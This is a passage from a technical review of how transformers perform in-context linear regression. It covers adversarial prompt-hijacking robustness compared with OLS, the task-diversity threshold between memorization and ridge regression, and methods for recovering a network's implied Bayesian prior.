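| OLS, altered inputs | GPT-2-style networks | Predictions similar to OLS at some depths |
| GPT-2-style, altered inputs | OLS | Much larger gaps between the predictions |

The second row rules out one gradient step as the method of the GPT-2-style networks, as their accuracy on ordinary prompts had already done.

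The comparison with OLS is more useful, because OLS and these networks make similar predictions on ordinary prompts. The gap between their predictions grew as the attack's target moved further from the correct label. When attacks altered the inputs, the gap was considerably larger for those built against the transformer than for those built against OLS. When attacks altered the labels, this difference appeared only in networks with 12 and 16 layers. Anwar and colleagues conclude that transformers probably have weaknesses that OLS lacks. They also report that the 16-layer network behaved anomalously throughout, and that the 12-layer and 2-layer networks sometimes did, so the poor results for large networks may not be due to depth alone.

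Altering one input was enough to hijack an eight-layer transformer, but altering labels generally took several. This makes the transformer look nonlinear in the labels, since altering one label is always enough to hijack a linear predictor. However, the gradient-based attack also struggled to hijack OLS with one label, although an exact solution exists. The attack used 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. If each step follows the gradient of the prompt's own squared error, the attack closes only about 40% of the distance to the target for a typical label. The search method may therefore explain part of the difficulty with transformers too.

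Training on corrupted prompts made the transformers more robust, and training on prompts with three altered examples also helped against prompts with seven. This training reduced ordinary accuracy moderately for label attacks and very slightly for input attacks. A network can resist label attacks by responding less to every label or by discounting labels that do not fit the others. Only the second response is nonlinear, so the scaling and addition tests could distinguish the two.

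Greater depth did not make the networks more robust. For classification, however, Li et al. (2025) concluded in *On the Robustness of Transformers Against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* that deeper transformers resisted misleading examples better. They attribute this to finer optimization steps. The tasks and attacks differ, so the two results do not directly conflict.

### Different algorithms or unfamiliar inputs

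Anwar and colleagues suggest that large transformers trained from different seeds may implement different algorithms, even though they perform about equally well on ordinary prompts. Poor transfer between two networks proves that they compute different functions. Whether it also shows that they use different algorithms depends on how much two versions of one algorithm can diverge on corrupted prompts.

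Two predictors that run the same algorithm with slightly different step sizes can diverge greatly on a corrupted prompt. In the table of corrupted examples, two gradient steps with η = 0.1 give 1.05 on the original prompt and −13.44 when the first input becomes 10. With η = 0.12, they give 1.18 and −20.12, so the gap between the two predictors grows from 0.13 to 6.68. An attack tuned to make one predictor output a target value would miss that target on the other.

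The attacker's search method makes this worse. Suppose two networks both approximate OLS, each with its own small errors. An attacker who searches over one network's inputs will tend to find prompts where its errors are large, and there is no reason to expect the same errors from the other network on those prompts. An attack built against OLS exploits a weakness that both networks should share if they follow OLS, so it should transfer better. The asymmetry that Anwar and colleagues found for altered inputs fits this account, but the account does not explain why OLS attacks transferred at only some depths.

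Corrupted prompts can also lie far from the training data. A standard Gaussian input in 20 dimensions reaches a length of 14 with a probability below 10⁻²⁷, so training on 32 million prompts would almost certainly never include an input that long. Attacks on GPT-2-style networks may need smaller changes than attacks on the linear layer, but the search did not constrain the altered inputs to a typical length.

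The experiment would be more informative with that restriction. The attacker could rotate an input while keeping its length fixed, or change a label only within the normal range. If attacks still failed to transfer between seeds, differences in how the networks handle extreme values could no longer explain the failure. That would strengthen the evidence that the networks use different algorithms.

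## Limited sets of training tasks and the diversity threshold

Most of the tests so far changed the prompts. An experimenter can also limit the training tasks by drawing M weight vectors from N(0, I) once and using only those. Every prompt still has new inputs and noise, so only the tasks repeat. The finite-pool Bayes predictor then minimizes the training loss, while ridge regression minimizes the error on new tasks from the Gaussian.

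How much the two predictors disagree depends on M. After many examples, the finite-pool predictor puts nearly all its weight on one task, so its error on a new task is roughly the squared distance to the nearest task in the pool. The table gives this squared distance for a typical new task in eight dimensions, which has a squared length of 8. It also shows how 128 million training prompts divide among the tasks.

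| M | Squared distance to the nearest pool task | Training prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,024 | 2.2 | 125,000 |
| 16,384 | 1.1 | 7,800 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.4 | 120 |

With noise variance 0.25, ridge regression has an error below 0.29 after 16 examples, whatever the pool size M. The finite-pool predictor would need a pool of around three million tasks to do as well on new tasks.

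On tasks from the pool, the ranking reverses. With 16,384 tasks, 15 examples are almost always enough to identify the right one, so the finite-pool predictor makes almost no avoidable error, while ridge regression's avoidable error is still about 0.3. A network that follows ridge regression therefore has a clearly higher training loss than one that follows the finite-pool predictor.

### The experiment of Raventós and colleagues

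Raventós and colleagues ran this test with 16 examples, d = 8 and σ² = 0.25. Their base network had 8 layers, 128-dimensional embeddings and 2 attention heads, and their small network had 4 layers, 64-dimensional embeddings and 2 heads. The base network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 prompts, for the total of 128 million prompts shown in the table. The learning rate rose for the first half of training and then fell.

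With up to about 2⁶ tasks, the base network matched the finite-pool predictor. The network was nearly optimal on pool tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more tasks, its error moved towards ridge regression's on both kinds of task, and it soon became far more accurate than the finite-pool predictor on new tasks.

This change was gradual, so the error curves alone do not give a threshold. Raventós and colleagues defined one by the effect of more data. They kept the pool fixed and raised the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024, which gave the network more prompts per task. Up to a point between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, the extra prompts brought the network closer to the finite-pool predictor. Above that point, they brought it closer to ridge regression, on pool tasks as well as new ones, although one would expect more prompts from the same pool to favor the finite-pool predictor.

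The total amount of training data mattered, not how it was divided into batches. Doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold as doubling the batch size, and networks with equal numbers of prompts per task behaved identically at batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512.

Raventós and colleagues extrapolated from a limited range of training lengths when they concluded that the gradual change would become a sharp transition with unlimited data per task.

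### What moves the threshold

The threshold varied with the regression problem, the network and the regularization.

| Setting | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Base network, d = 8 | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ |
| Small network, d = 8 | 2¹¹ to 2¹² |
| 12-layer network, d = 8, 16 and 32 | About 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ |
| Base network, more weight decay | Lower |
| Base network, wider embeddings | Unchanged |
| Small network, wider embeddings or more layers | Higher |
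| Base network, tasks from a Laplace distribution | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ |

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the diversity threshold. Above the threshold, however, it left the networks further from ridge regression, so its effect on their performance on new tasks was mixed.

In the experiments on dimension, prompts had 2d examples and the noise grew with d to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold roughly doubled whenever d doubled. For the finite-pool predictor to approach ridge regression, the number of tasks must grow much faster, because a pool of fixed size covers a high-dimensional space sparsely. With 2²⁰ tasks, the squared distance from a new task to its nearest neighbour in the pool is about 0.4 in eight dimensions and 3.7 in sixteen. With this many tasks, the networks stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the finite-pool predictor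 moved further from it as d increased.

The effects of width and depth on the small network suggest a limit on memory. By the usual parameter count for this architecture, the base network has about 1.6 million parameters and the small one about 0.2 million, a ratio of eight, and their thresholds also differ by a factor of about eight. But wider embeddings did not move the base network's threshold, so parameter count alone cannot explain the difference between the two networks.

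### Controls for incomplete memorization

A network might look like ridge regression because it has memorized the pool of training tasks badly or has not trained for long enough, so Raventós and colleagues tested for both possibilities in several ways.

**Interpolated tasks.** They took pairs of pool tasks and tested the networks on tasks along the path between them, keeping the length of the weight vector fixed. Halfway between two perpendicular tasks of squared length 8, the test task is at a squared distance of 4.7 from each, so copying either one gives a poor prediction. The network trained on 2⁵ tasks followed the finite-pool predictor along the whole path. With 2¹⁰ training tasks, it was better than that predictor at the midpoint but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it was as good as ridge regression.

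A network that stored every task imprecisely would treat each one as a small region of similar tasks. A smoothed predictor models this by replacing each pool task in the prior with a Gaussian centred on it, using the width that gives the lowest error on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more tasks in the pool, the network still beat this predictor. This rules out equal imprecision across all tasks as the explanation, but not the possibility that the network stores some tasks well and others not at all.

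Training small networks for 2 million steps on batches of 512, eight times the standard amount of data, did not change the diversity threshold.

Below the threshold, a network's distance from ridge regression first falls during training and then rises. For up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the training step at which the distance began to rise grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, the distance kept falling until training ended, past the step at which this law predicts a rise. Raventós and colleagues interpret the break as a change in the learning dynamics and not just a lack of training. They acknowledge that training was finite and the learning rate was decaying. The decay is a real limitation because it suppresses the slow, late changes that the test is meant to detect.

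They also averaged the weights of two small networks, one trained on a finite pool of tasks and the other on unlimited tasks. The averaged network's training loss was barely higher than that of the original two for pools of about 2¹³ tasks or more, but much higher for smaller pools. Networks trained on large pools therefore appear to reach the same region of weight space as those trained on unlimited tasks, at least when both start from the same initial weights, as they did here.

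These checks make a lack of training unlikely over the range tested, but they cannot exclude a very slow drift towards the finite-pool predictor, because a network's distance from ridge regression also includes its approximation error. Suppose the two predictors differ by 0.1 per dimension. A network 5% of the way from ridge regression to the finite-pool predictor, with an unrelated error of 0.02, is at a distance of 0.020 from ridge regression. If it later moves to 10% of the way while its unrelated error falls to 0.005, the distance falls to 0.006, even though the network has moved towards the finite-pool predictor.

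### Why ridge regression comes first

Surprisingly, a network can learn ridge regression even when its training tasks come from a finite pool. One reason is that ridge regression is nearly the best linear method for that pool.

Consider predictors that are linear in the labels, ŵ = By. For given inputs, the average squared error of the weights over the pool is

tr[(I − BX)S(I − BX)ᵀ] + σ² tr(BBᵀ), with S = (1/M) Σₘ w⁽ᵐ⁾w⁽ᵐ⁾ᵀ.

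This formula depends on the pool only through S. If S = I, the best B is that of ridge regression with λ = σ², however few tasks the pool contains. For a random pool in eight dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the eigenvalues of S between about 0.42 and 1.83 when M = 64, and between 0.96 and 1.04 when M = 16,384. A pool's second moments can therefore be close to the Gaussian's even when the pool is far too small to cover the space of tasks. To do better than ridge regression on a large pool, the network's predictions must be nonlinear in the labels.

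Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, developed a theory of this kind for kernel regression, a method with fixed features. They expanded the finite-pool predictor in polynomials of the numbers in the prompt and showed that, as data increase, kernel regression learns the terms in order of degree:

- The first-degree term predicts with the average pool task.
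- The main third-degree term is proportional to the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x).
- Higher terms depend on finer statistics of the pool, such as its skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy its tails are).

A Gaussian has no finer statistics than its mean and covariance. Turnbull and Simon therefore describe ridge regression as approximately the finite-pool predictor cut off at degree three, and generalizing to new tasks as underfitting the training objective. This would also explain why a network can generalize first and memorize later.

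The approximation is rough for the prompts in these experiments. For a pool with mean zero, the third-degree term is the best single gradient step from the earlier sections. It keeps n/(n + d + 1) of the coefficient on average, which is 64% for 16 examples in eight dimensions. Turnbull and Simon give the same fraction and note that a fifth-degree term can add another 21%. Since one gradient step has about ten times the error of ridge regression in this setting, the theory explains the order of learning better than how closely transformers match ridge regression.

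### Networks that approach ridge regression and then leave it

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed networks through training. The networks had two layers and 2.65 million parameters, and the regression tasks had d = 8, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.125. Each pool of training tasks contained all the smaller ones, so all the networks had one training task in common and could be compared on it.

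| M | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the finite-pool predictor |
| 182 and 256 | Ended between the two |
| 362 or more | Approached ridge regression and stayed there |

They also looked for the main directions in which the predictions of all the networks varied during training, without using either predictor to find them. The second direction largely matched the difference between ridge regression and the finite-pool predictor. As M rose towards the threshold, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning away. This is good evidence that the two predictors describe a real feature of training, though the first two directions together accounted for only 27.5% of the variation.

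Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with a result from Bayesian statistics. For n training samples, the posterior over a network's weights favours the solution with the lower value of

n × loss + c × log n,

where c measures complexity, roughly as an effective number of parameters. If the finite-pool solution has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression and a c that is 50 higher, it becomes the better of the two after about 55,000 samples. Halving the loss advantage and doubling the complexity gap delays this to about 250,000. More tasks should have both effects.

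Their measurements partly agreed. The loss advantage shrank as M grew, and the estimated complexity of the networks that ended near the finite-pool predictor rose above that of the ridge-like ones. But this estimate stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which surprised them and may mean that those networks only partly implemented the predictor. A larger problem is that the formula always favours the finite-pool solution eventually, whereas their networks with large pools never left ridge regression. They list limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to change as possible reasons, but leave the question open. The formula is also only an analogy, because training by gradient descent is not Bayesian inference over the weights.

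### A quantitative account of the trade-off

Wurgaft and colleagues turned a similar idea into numerical predictions. They model the network's output as

p × (finite-pool prediction) + (1 − p) × (ridge prediction),

where the log-odds of p after N training steps are

log(p / (1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is the finite-pool predictor's advantage in training loss. ΔK is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor and raising the results to a power β. As M grows, ΔK increases because a larger pool takes more data to store, while ΔL shrinks. With the exponent α, evidence from training can accumulate more slowly than the number of steps increases.

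They fitted only α, β and γ, using part of the data from 11 training runs. For linear regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. Because the two predictors often agree, any mixture of them would score fairly well on that measure. The 0.99 correlation between p and the network's measured position between the predictors is more convincing because it tests the mixing weight directly. They tested the formula on pool tasks, not new ones.

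Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of steps at which the network is halfway between the predictors:

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α = 0.5 and a larger pool doubles ΔK and halves ΔL, the halfway point comes 16 times later. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that N* would grow faster than proportionally with the number of tasks, and confirmed this in a simpler setting where the network estimates the proportions of coloured balls in an urn. The last two measured points departed from the curve, which the researchers attribute to the learning-rate schedule.

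This is consistent with the M^0.47 law of Raventós and colleagues. Their turning point is when a network begins to move away from ridge regression, while N* is when it is halfway to the finite-pool predictor. Each doubling of the pool can delay the start of this transition slightly while making the rest of it much longer.

The two groups disagree about large pools. In the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks drifted slowly towards the finite-pool predictor even with many tasks. They measured relative distance, which can show a drift that the distance from ridge regression alone would hide, because unrelated errors add to both distances and largely cancel. Nobody has shown the same drift above the threshold in the regression experiment, but the result weakens the claim that more data always moves such networks towards ridge regression.

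### Exact results for linear attention

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) calculates the errors of one layer of linear attention on pool tasks and new tasks as the dimension d goes to infinity. The numbers of examples and tasks grow in proportion to d, and the number of training prompts in proportion to d². Parts of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agreed with it.

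The difference between the two errors measures how much the layer relies on the pool. With long prompts, plenty of training data, no label noise and tasks scaled to an average squared length of 1, it is

1 − M/d for M < d, and 0 for M > d.

When the number of training tasks M is less than d, the tasks span only M dimensions, and on average a fraction 1 − M/d of a new task's squared length lies outside that span. The layer loses this part, as it did in the experiments on tasks outside the training subspace. With shorter prompts or less data, the gap remains at M = d and shrinks in proportion to d/M for large M. The finite-pool predictor would need a number of tasks exponential in d to close the gap.

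Results for low-rank tasks confirm that the span of the tasks matters here, not d. In the theory of Takanami and colleagues, the layer can learn the whole task subspace once there are more tasks than the subspace has dimensions. They also treat the number of tasks and the number of prompts per task separately. When tasks and data are plentiful, more prompts per task reduce the noise in the layer's predictions, including those for new tasks.

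The transition at M = d is a different phenomenon from the threshold at 2¹⁴ because, as Turnbull and Simon point out, linear attention cannot express the finite-pool predictor. "Memorization" in this theory means fitting the span and covariance of the pool, whereas in the transformers of Raventós and colleagues it means identifying individual tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows that when a linear attention layer is trained, its error on new tasks rises during training if the pool is small and falls steadily if the pool is large. A rising error on new tasks is therefore not enough to show that a network has adopted the finite-pool predictor.

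Lu and colleagues also trained small softmax-attention transformers with d = 20, 40 and 80. The gap between pool tasks and new tasks came close to zero before M reached d, at pool sizes where the networks of Raventós and colleagues still followed the finite-pool predictor. However, with 20 tasks in 20 dimensions, Lu and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 4,000 prompts (200 per task), while the base network above saw two million different prompts per task with a pool of 64. The networks of Lu and colleagues were also much smaller, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data.

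### Task count, data per task and the shape of the pool

If the total number of prompts is fixed, adding tasks also reduces the number of prompts per task. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) includes an experiment that divided 1.2 million prompts among 24 to 192 tasks, so the prompts per task fell from 50,000 to 6,250. The gap between pool tasks and new tasks narrowed, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

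Raventós and colleagues separated the effect of the number of training tasks, M, from that of the data per task by varying the batch size at a fixed M. Increasing the data per task had opposite effects above and below the threshold, so data per task cannot be the only cause of the transition. But a network trained on too little data per task will not reach the finite-pool predictor, even when the pool is small.

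Turnbull and Simon argue that the fundamental factor is how Gaussian the pool of training tasks is, rather than either quantity. They first trained a network with fixed random features on four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. Each prompt had 96 examples, enough for the third-degree term to be accurate. The network began to learn that term after about a million prompts. Once it had learned the term, it predicted new tasks almost perfectly, and it had still not memorized the pool after a billion prompts.

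They then trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks, adjusting each pool to have mean zero and identity covariance. They used d = 8, 16 examples and σ² = 0.25.

| Pool of 256 tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| Gaussian draws | Approached ridge regression, then memorized |
| Symmetric, with kurtosis reduced to 30% | Approached ridge regression, memorized later |
| Symmetric, with kurtosis removed | Stayed close to ridge regression throughout training |

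"Kurtosis" here covers all the fourth-order statistics that a Gaussian would not have. Comparing the second and third pools is cleaner, because the first also lacks their symmetry. With the same number of tasks and training, changing the pool's shape delayed memorization beyond the end of the run. The task count therefore cannot be the direct cause, and a random pool's size probably matters largely because larger samples have statistics closer to the Gaussian's. The finite-pool predictor still has the lowest training loss for the third pool, however, and according to the theory, memorization would eventually occur.

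Results from networks trained on Laplace tasks suggest a change to this account. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so ridge regression is not the best predictor for it. Raventós and colleagues found that, above the threshold, more data brought their networks' error on new Laplace tasks closer to that of a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. A pool can thus be far from Gaussian and still lead to generalization, which seems to depend on how well the pool's statistics match those of the distribution that produced it.

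"Task diversity" can also mean how many kinds of task the training data include, as Kwon and colleagues note, or how widely the tasks spread in angle. Angular spread had its own threshold in the experiments on caps of a sphere.

### Both predictors in one network

A network can use different predictors on different prompts. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied several kinds of synthetic data, including linear regression in six dimensions with a 16-layer transformer. They found that one network can retrieve known tasks and learn new ones from the prompt. On known tasks, its hidden states were close to weighted averages of vectors that each represented one training task. On new tasks, the hidden states used a nearly perpendicular set of directions, which appeared only when training included enough tasks.

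A Bayesian predictor can behave in the same way if its prior puts some probability on the pool and the rest on the full Gaussian. In a one-dimensional example, the prior puts probability one half on the pool {−1, 1} and one half on the Gaussian N(0, 1), with σ² = 0.25. The prompt has four inputs, all equal to 1, and four identical labels.

| Labels | Finite-pool estimate | Ridge estimate | Posterior probability of the pool | Combined estimate |
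|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| All 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The combined predictor uses the pool when a pool task fits and otherwise comes close to ridge regression. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, however, p depends on training and not on the prompt. If p were one half, the estimate for labels of 0.3 would be 0.64. Testing intermediate networks on new tasks could therefore separate the two accounts, while tests on pool tasks would show little of the difference.

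### Is this behaviour "non-Bayesian"?

Raventós and colleagues chose the label because their results conflict with an earlier theory, which held that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over the tasks seen in training. Above the threshold, their networks had a higher training loss than the theory predicts and solved tasks that have zero probability under its prior. These results are strong evidence that the networks were not doing exact inference over the training tasks.

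The label "non-Bayesian" is misleading as a general description, because ridge regression is Bayesian under the Gaussian prior. The Laplace result supports the same conclusion for another prior. The networks had in effect replaced the M training tasks with a smooth distribution that could have produced them, as statisticians do when they fit a distribution to a sample.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the whole process can count as Bayesian if one includes a prior in favour of simple predictors. Their formula makes testable predictions, but they fitted the strength of the preference for simplicity to the networks' behaviour, and its value differs between networks. The argument shows that training resembles Bayesian model selection under a suitable prior, but not where that prior comes from. The next section covers the separate problem of recovering the prior implied by a network's predictions.

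### Task, network or training budget?

The threshold depends on more than the regression task. With the same d and the same number of examples, it was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ for the base network of Raventós and colleagues and between 128 and 362 for the two-layer network of Carroll and colleagues. The second network had more parameters but a threshold roughly a hundred times lower, so the threshold does not follow a simple rule based on parameter count. Depth may be part of the reason, since extra layers raised the threshold of the small network. The two studies also used different noise levels and definitions of the threshold.

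The threshold depends partly on the task, since it rose with d in the same 12-layer architecture. It also depends on regularization. The effect of the training budget is less clear. Training the small network on eight times as much data did not change its threshold, but the accounts based on loss and complexity imply that longer training should let networks memorize larger pools of tasks.

A study of a different problem suggests how both could be true. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They found evidence of two thresholds:

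- Below the first, the network memorizes the chains before it can learn the general method. This threshold depends on which of two internal circuits forms faster.
- Between the two, the network learns the general method and later replaces it with memorization.
- Above the second, it keeps the general method indefinitely, apparently because it cannot store and retrieve so many chains.

The time a network spent on the general method grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the second threshold. A threshold measured after a fixed amount of training would therefore lie somewhat below K₂ and rise only slowly with more training. This would fit the regression results, but Gibson and colleagues inferred K₂ partly by extrapolation, and nobody has established a second threshold for regression.

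In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the time to memorize keeps growing with the pool, with no capacity limit of this kind. It becomes infinite only if the finite-pool predictor loses its advantage in training loss. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour over the range of M tested so far. They would differ for a network trained on a pool slightly above its measured threshold for perhaps a hundred times longer, without learning-rate decay. Its relative distance from ridge regression would stay flat if there were a true capacity limit and slowly rise if there were not.

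## What matching and mismatched predictions can show

Most experiments so far rely on inferring either that a network probably uses a candidate method because its predictions match the method's, or that it probably uses another method because they differ. Both inferences are limited, because predictions are evidence about the function a network computes, and several algorithms can compute the same function.

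### Different algorithms with the same predictions

Suppose the predictions of ridge regression and few-step gradient descent differ on some test prompts by much more than the network's error. If the network matches ridge regression on those prompts, it is not running few-step gradient descent, but it could still arrive at the ridge weights in more than one way.

The simplest alternative to the closed-form solution is gradient descent on the ridge objective. Each step is

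wⱼ₊₁ = wⱼ − η[(XᵀX + λI)wⱼ − Xᵀy],

and after k steps from zero the shrinkage factor in a direction with eigenvalue s is

s/(s + λ) · [1 − (1 − η(s + λ))ᵏ].

If η is small enough, the term in square brackets approaches 1 as k grows, leaving only the ridge factor. This holds for every X and y, so no choice of inputs, labels or query can separate the converged gradient descent from the closed-form ridge solution.

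However, a network has a fixed number of layers, so it may have to stop early. In the prompt with inputs 1 and 2, labels 1 and 3, and λ = 0.25, ten gradient descent steps with step size η = 0.1 give an estimate within 0.001 of the ridge value, 1.333. If the inputs double, the same ten steps give −0.19, while the ridge value is 0.69. Large inputs can therefore reveal a network that uses a fixed step size, but not one that chooses its step size from the prompt and takes enough steps.

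*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal steps. The prediction difference tests only behavioural faithfulness.

### Algorithms that work only over the training range

A clear mismatch refutes the claim that a network computes a certain function on all prompts, but the network may still approximate that function on its training prompts.

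For example, suppose a network approximates OLS with three iterations of Newton's method, always starting from M₀ = I/20. For an eigenvalue s, the missing fraction of the OLS coefficient is (1 − s/20)⁸, which is below 0.4% when s is between 10 and 30. If nearly all the training prompts have eigenvalues in that range, training does little to reduce errors outside it. The table compares the network's distance from OLS, as a fraction of the OLS coefficient, with that of two other predictors.

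| Predictor | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 30 | s = 35 | s = 40 | s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Newton iterations | 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 25.6 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| One gradient step, η = 1/20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

At s = 50, the Newton network is much further from OLS than the other two, although it is the only one that approximates a matrix inverse. Testing only at s = 50 would therefore be misleading.

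**Graded shifts** reveal more than a single extreme test because the experimenter can compare the whole curve with each candidate's formula. The Newton network stays close to OLS until the eigenvalues leave the training range, and then its error rises steeply. One gradient step is already inaccurate inside the range, and the gap for ridge regression shrinks as s grows. However, a gradual rise in error, as in the subspace failures, is not decisive by itself, because it fits both a regression solver that receives badly embedded inputs and a network with no general solver.

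Retraining on a wider distribution tests whether the architecture can handle the new prompts. If it succeeds after retraining, its size and layers did not cause the original failure. If it still fails, as a single linear attention layer does with varied covariances, the architecture or the training procedure is probably the obstacle. But success is only indirect evidence about the original network, since the retrained one may have learned a different method.

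Retraining also gives a measured error floor for the shifted prompts. This floor is the retrained network's distance from its own Bayes-optimal predictor, which shows how closely a network of that size can follow a known function on those prompts. The floor measured on standard prompts can be too low, because skewed or very large inputs may be harder for any network of that size. A mismatch in the original network that is no larger than the retrained network's distance is weak evidence about the original network's algorithm.

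Training networks from **several seeds** helps to distinguish a shared rule from arbitrary extrapolation. Suppose a candidate predictor gives 1.0 for a prompt, one group of four networks gives 1.4, 0.6, 1.5 and 0.5, and another gives 1.4, 1.5, 1.45 and 1.45. Both groups have a mean squared difference from the candidate of about 0.20. In the first group, the errors cancel on average, which suggests that each network extrapolates in its own way. In the second, the predictions cluster around 1.45, so it makes sense to look for a rule that predicts that value. Poor attack transfer between seeds is a mismatch of the first kind.

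Models trained from different seeds share an architecture and a training distribution, so they can share a failure unrelated to the regression method. A mismatch supports a rival method most strongly when the rival's formula predicts its size and direction in advance, as gradient descent did for the linear layer of von Oswald and colleagues on wide inputs.

### Two priors with the same mean prediction

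Bayesian accounts are also ambiguous because different beliefs about the task can have the same average, and most of the networks discussed so far output only a single number.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, illustrate this in two dimensions with a single data point, x = (1, 1) with label 1. They compare a Gaussian prior with a spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is either close to zero or drawn from a broad distribution. Both posteriors have mean weights (0.5, 0.5), so both give a mean prediction of 0 for the query (1, −1). But the predicted labels form a single peak around 0 under the Gaussian posterior and two peaks under the spike-and-slab posterior, which puts more probability on tasks where only one weight is large.

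The predictions coincide because the two weights must sum to 1 if noise is negligible, and any prior that treats the coordinates alike gives them equal means. Agreement on this prompt is therefore very weak evidence for a Gaussian prior.

However, the two priors cannot give the same mean prediction on every prompt if the noise is Gaussian with known variance σ² > 0. For any input x, if the prompt has one example at x and the query is also x, the formula from the discussion of label scaling links the prediction to the density of labels. The predictions for all possible labels therefore determine that density. Removing the known noise gives the distribution of w·x, and these distributions for all x determine the prior. Mean predictions can therefore identify the prior in principle, but in practice this would need extremely accurate predictions, including for labels that almost never occur in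 training. A small average difference on one set of prompts is not enough to identify the prior.

### Recovering a network's implied prior

Aswadi and colleagues instead recover the prior and posterior from sequences that the network generates. The method, predictive Monte Carlo, has four steps:

1. Start with a prompt, or with no examples at all.
2. Draw a new input from N(0, I), and draw its label at random from the network's predicted distribution.
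3. Add the pair to the prompt and repeat.
4. Fit OLS to the completed sequence. The fitted weights are one sample of the task.

Repeating the procedure from the same prompt gives samples from the network's implied posterior, and starting without examples gives samples from its implied prior. This works because, if a predictor is exactly Bayesian, drawing each label from its predictions produces sequences with the same distribution as drawing one task from the posterior and using it for all the labels. With enough labels, OLS recovers that task.

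The method needs a network that outputs a distribution, so Aswadi and colleagues divided the labels into 256 bins and trained the network to predict the bin. They used the usual setting of d = 8 and σ² = 0.25, with 64 examples per sequence. The network had two layers and about 3.5 million parameters. They trained one network for each pool size M, doubling M from 1 to 65,536. Test prompts had eight examples, and each generated continuation had 56. They drew 3,000 samples for each prior and 100 for each posterior.

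With M = 8, the implied prior was concentrated near the eight training tasks rather than spread out like the Gaussian. On prompts from the pool, the implied posterior closely matched that of the finite-pool Bayes predictor. This is better evidence for that predictor than matching predictions alone, because both the prior and the update agree with it.

As the pool size M grew, the implied posterior moved from the finite-pool posterior towards the Gaussian one, on both pool tasks and new tasks. This reproduces the diversity threshold of Raventós and colleagues without relying on mean predictions. The implied prior was less informative at large M, because a large random pool looks much like the Gaussian it came from. With M = 32, the network first approached the Gaussian posterior during training and later moved to the finite-pool one, as Carroll and colleagues had also found.

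In regression, the new measure supports the earlier conclusions. It revealed more in the urn setting that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. With prompts of 16 draws, the posterior showed the shift between the two predictors, but comparing predictions did not.

### The mismatch on new tasks

On a new-task prompt, the regression network with M = 8 had an implied posterior that matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues give two possible explanations and do not know which is right. The network may really differ from both predictors, or the conditions that make the method valid may not hold.

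The main condition is that the generated examples eventually become exchangeable, so that the sequence settles on a single task. A network that follows exact Bayesian inference satisfies this automatically, but a trained network might not. The martingale property is sufficient. It requires that the network's later prediction for a given input, averaged over the labels it might generate next, equal its current prediction. If adding its own labels steadily raised the network's predictions, for instance, the fitted weights would partly reflect this drift rather than a belief about the original prompt.

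Aswadi and colleagues did not verify this condition or any of the weaker ones for their networks, and they know of no computationally practical test. They cite studies in which language models and TabPFN, a transformer for small data tables, violated the martingale property. In another study they cite, TabPFN violated a weaker condition but still gave well-calibrated posteriors, so a violation does not necessarily make the samples useless. They argue that when the samples match a known posterior, the match itself supports the result, but no such match is available on new tasks.

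The finite length of the continuations may also contribute. Suppose the network matches the finite-pool predictor exactly and, after eight examples of a new task, generates the remaining labels from one pool task. The final OLS fit then includes eight labels from the new task and 56 from the pool task, so its estimate lies about an eighth of the way from the pool task to the new one. If the tasks are a distance of 3 apart, this shifts the estimate by almost 0.4, about twice the typical sampling error of the fit. The samples would then not match the finite-pool posterior, even though the network matched the finite-pool predictor. Fitting only the generated examples would remove this shift, and running the procedure on the exact finite-pool predictor would show how large it is.

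Aswadi and colleagues used one random seed for their main networks, so they cannot tell whether other networks would give the same unexplained posterior. Even if a network's predictions matched a posterior's perfectly, they would not show which algorithm the network used, because it could compute the posterior with a closed-form formula, by iterating or by looking up stored tasks.

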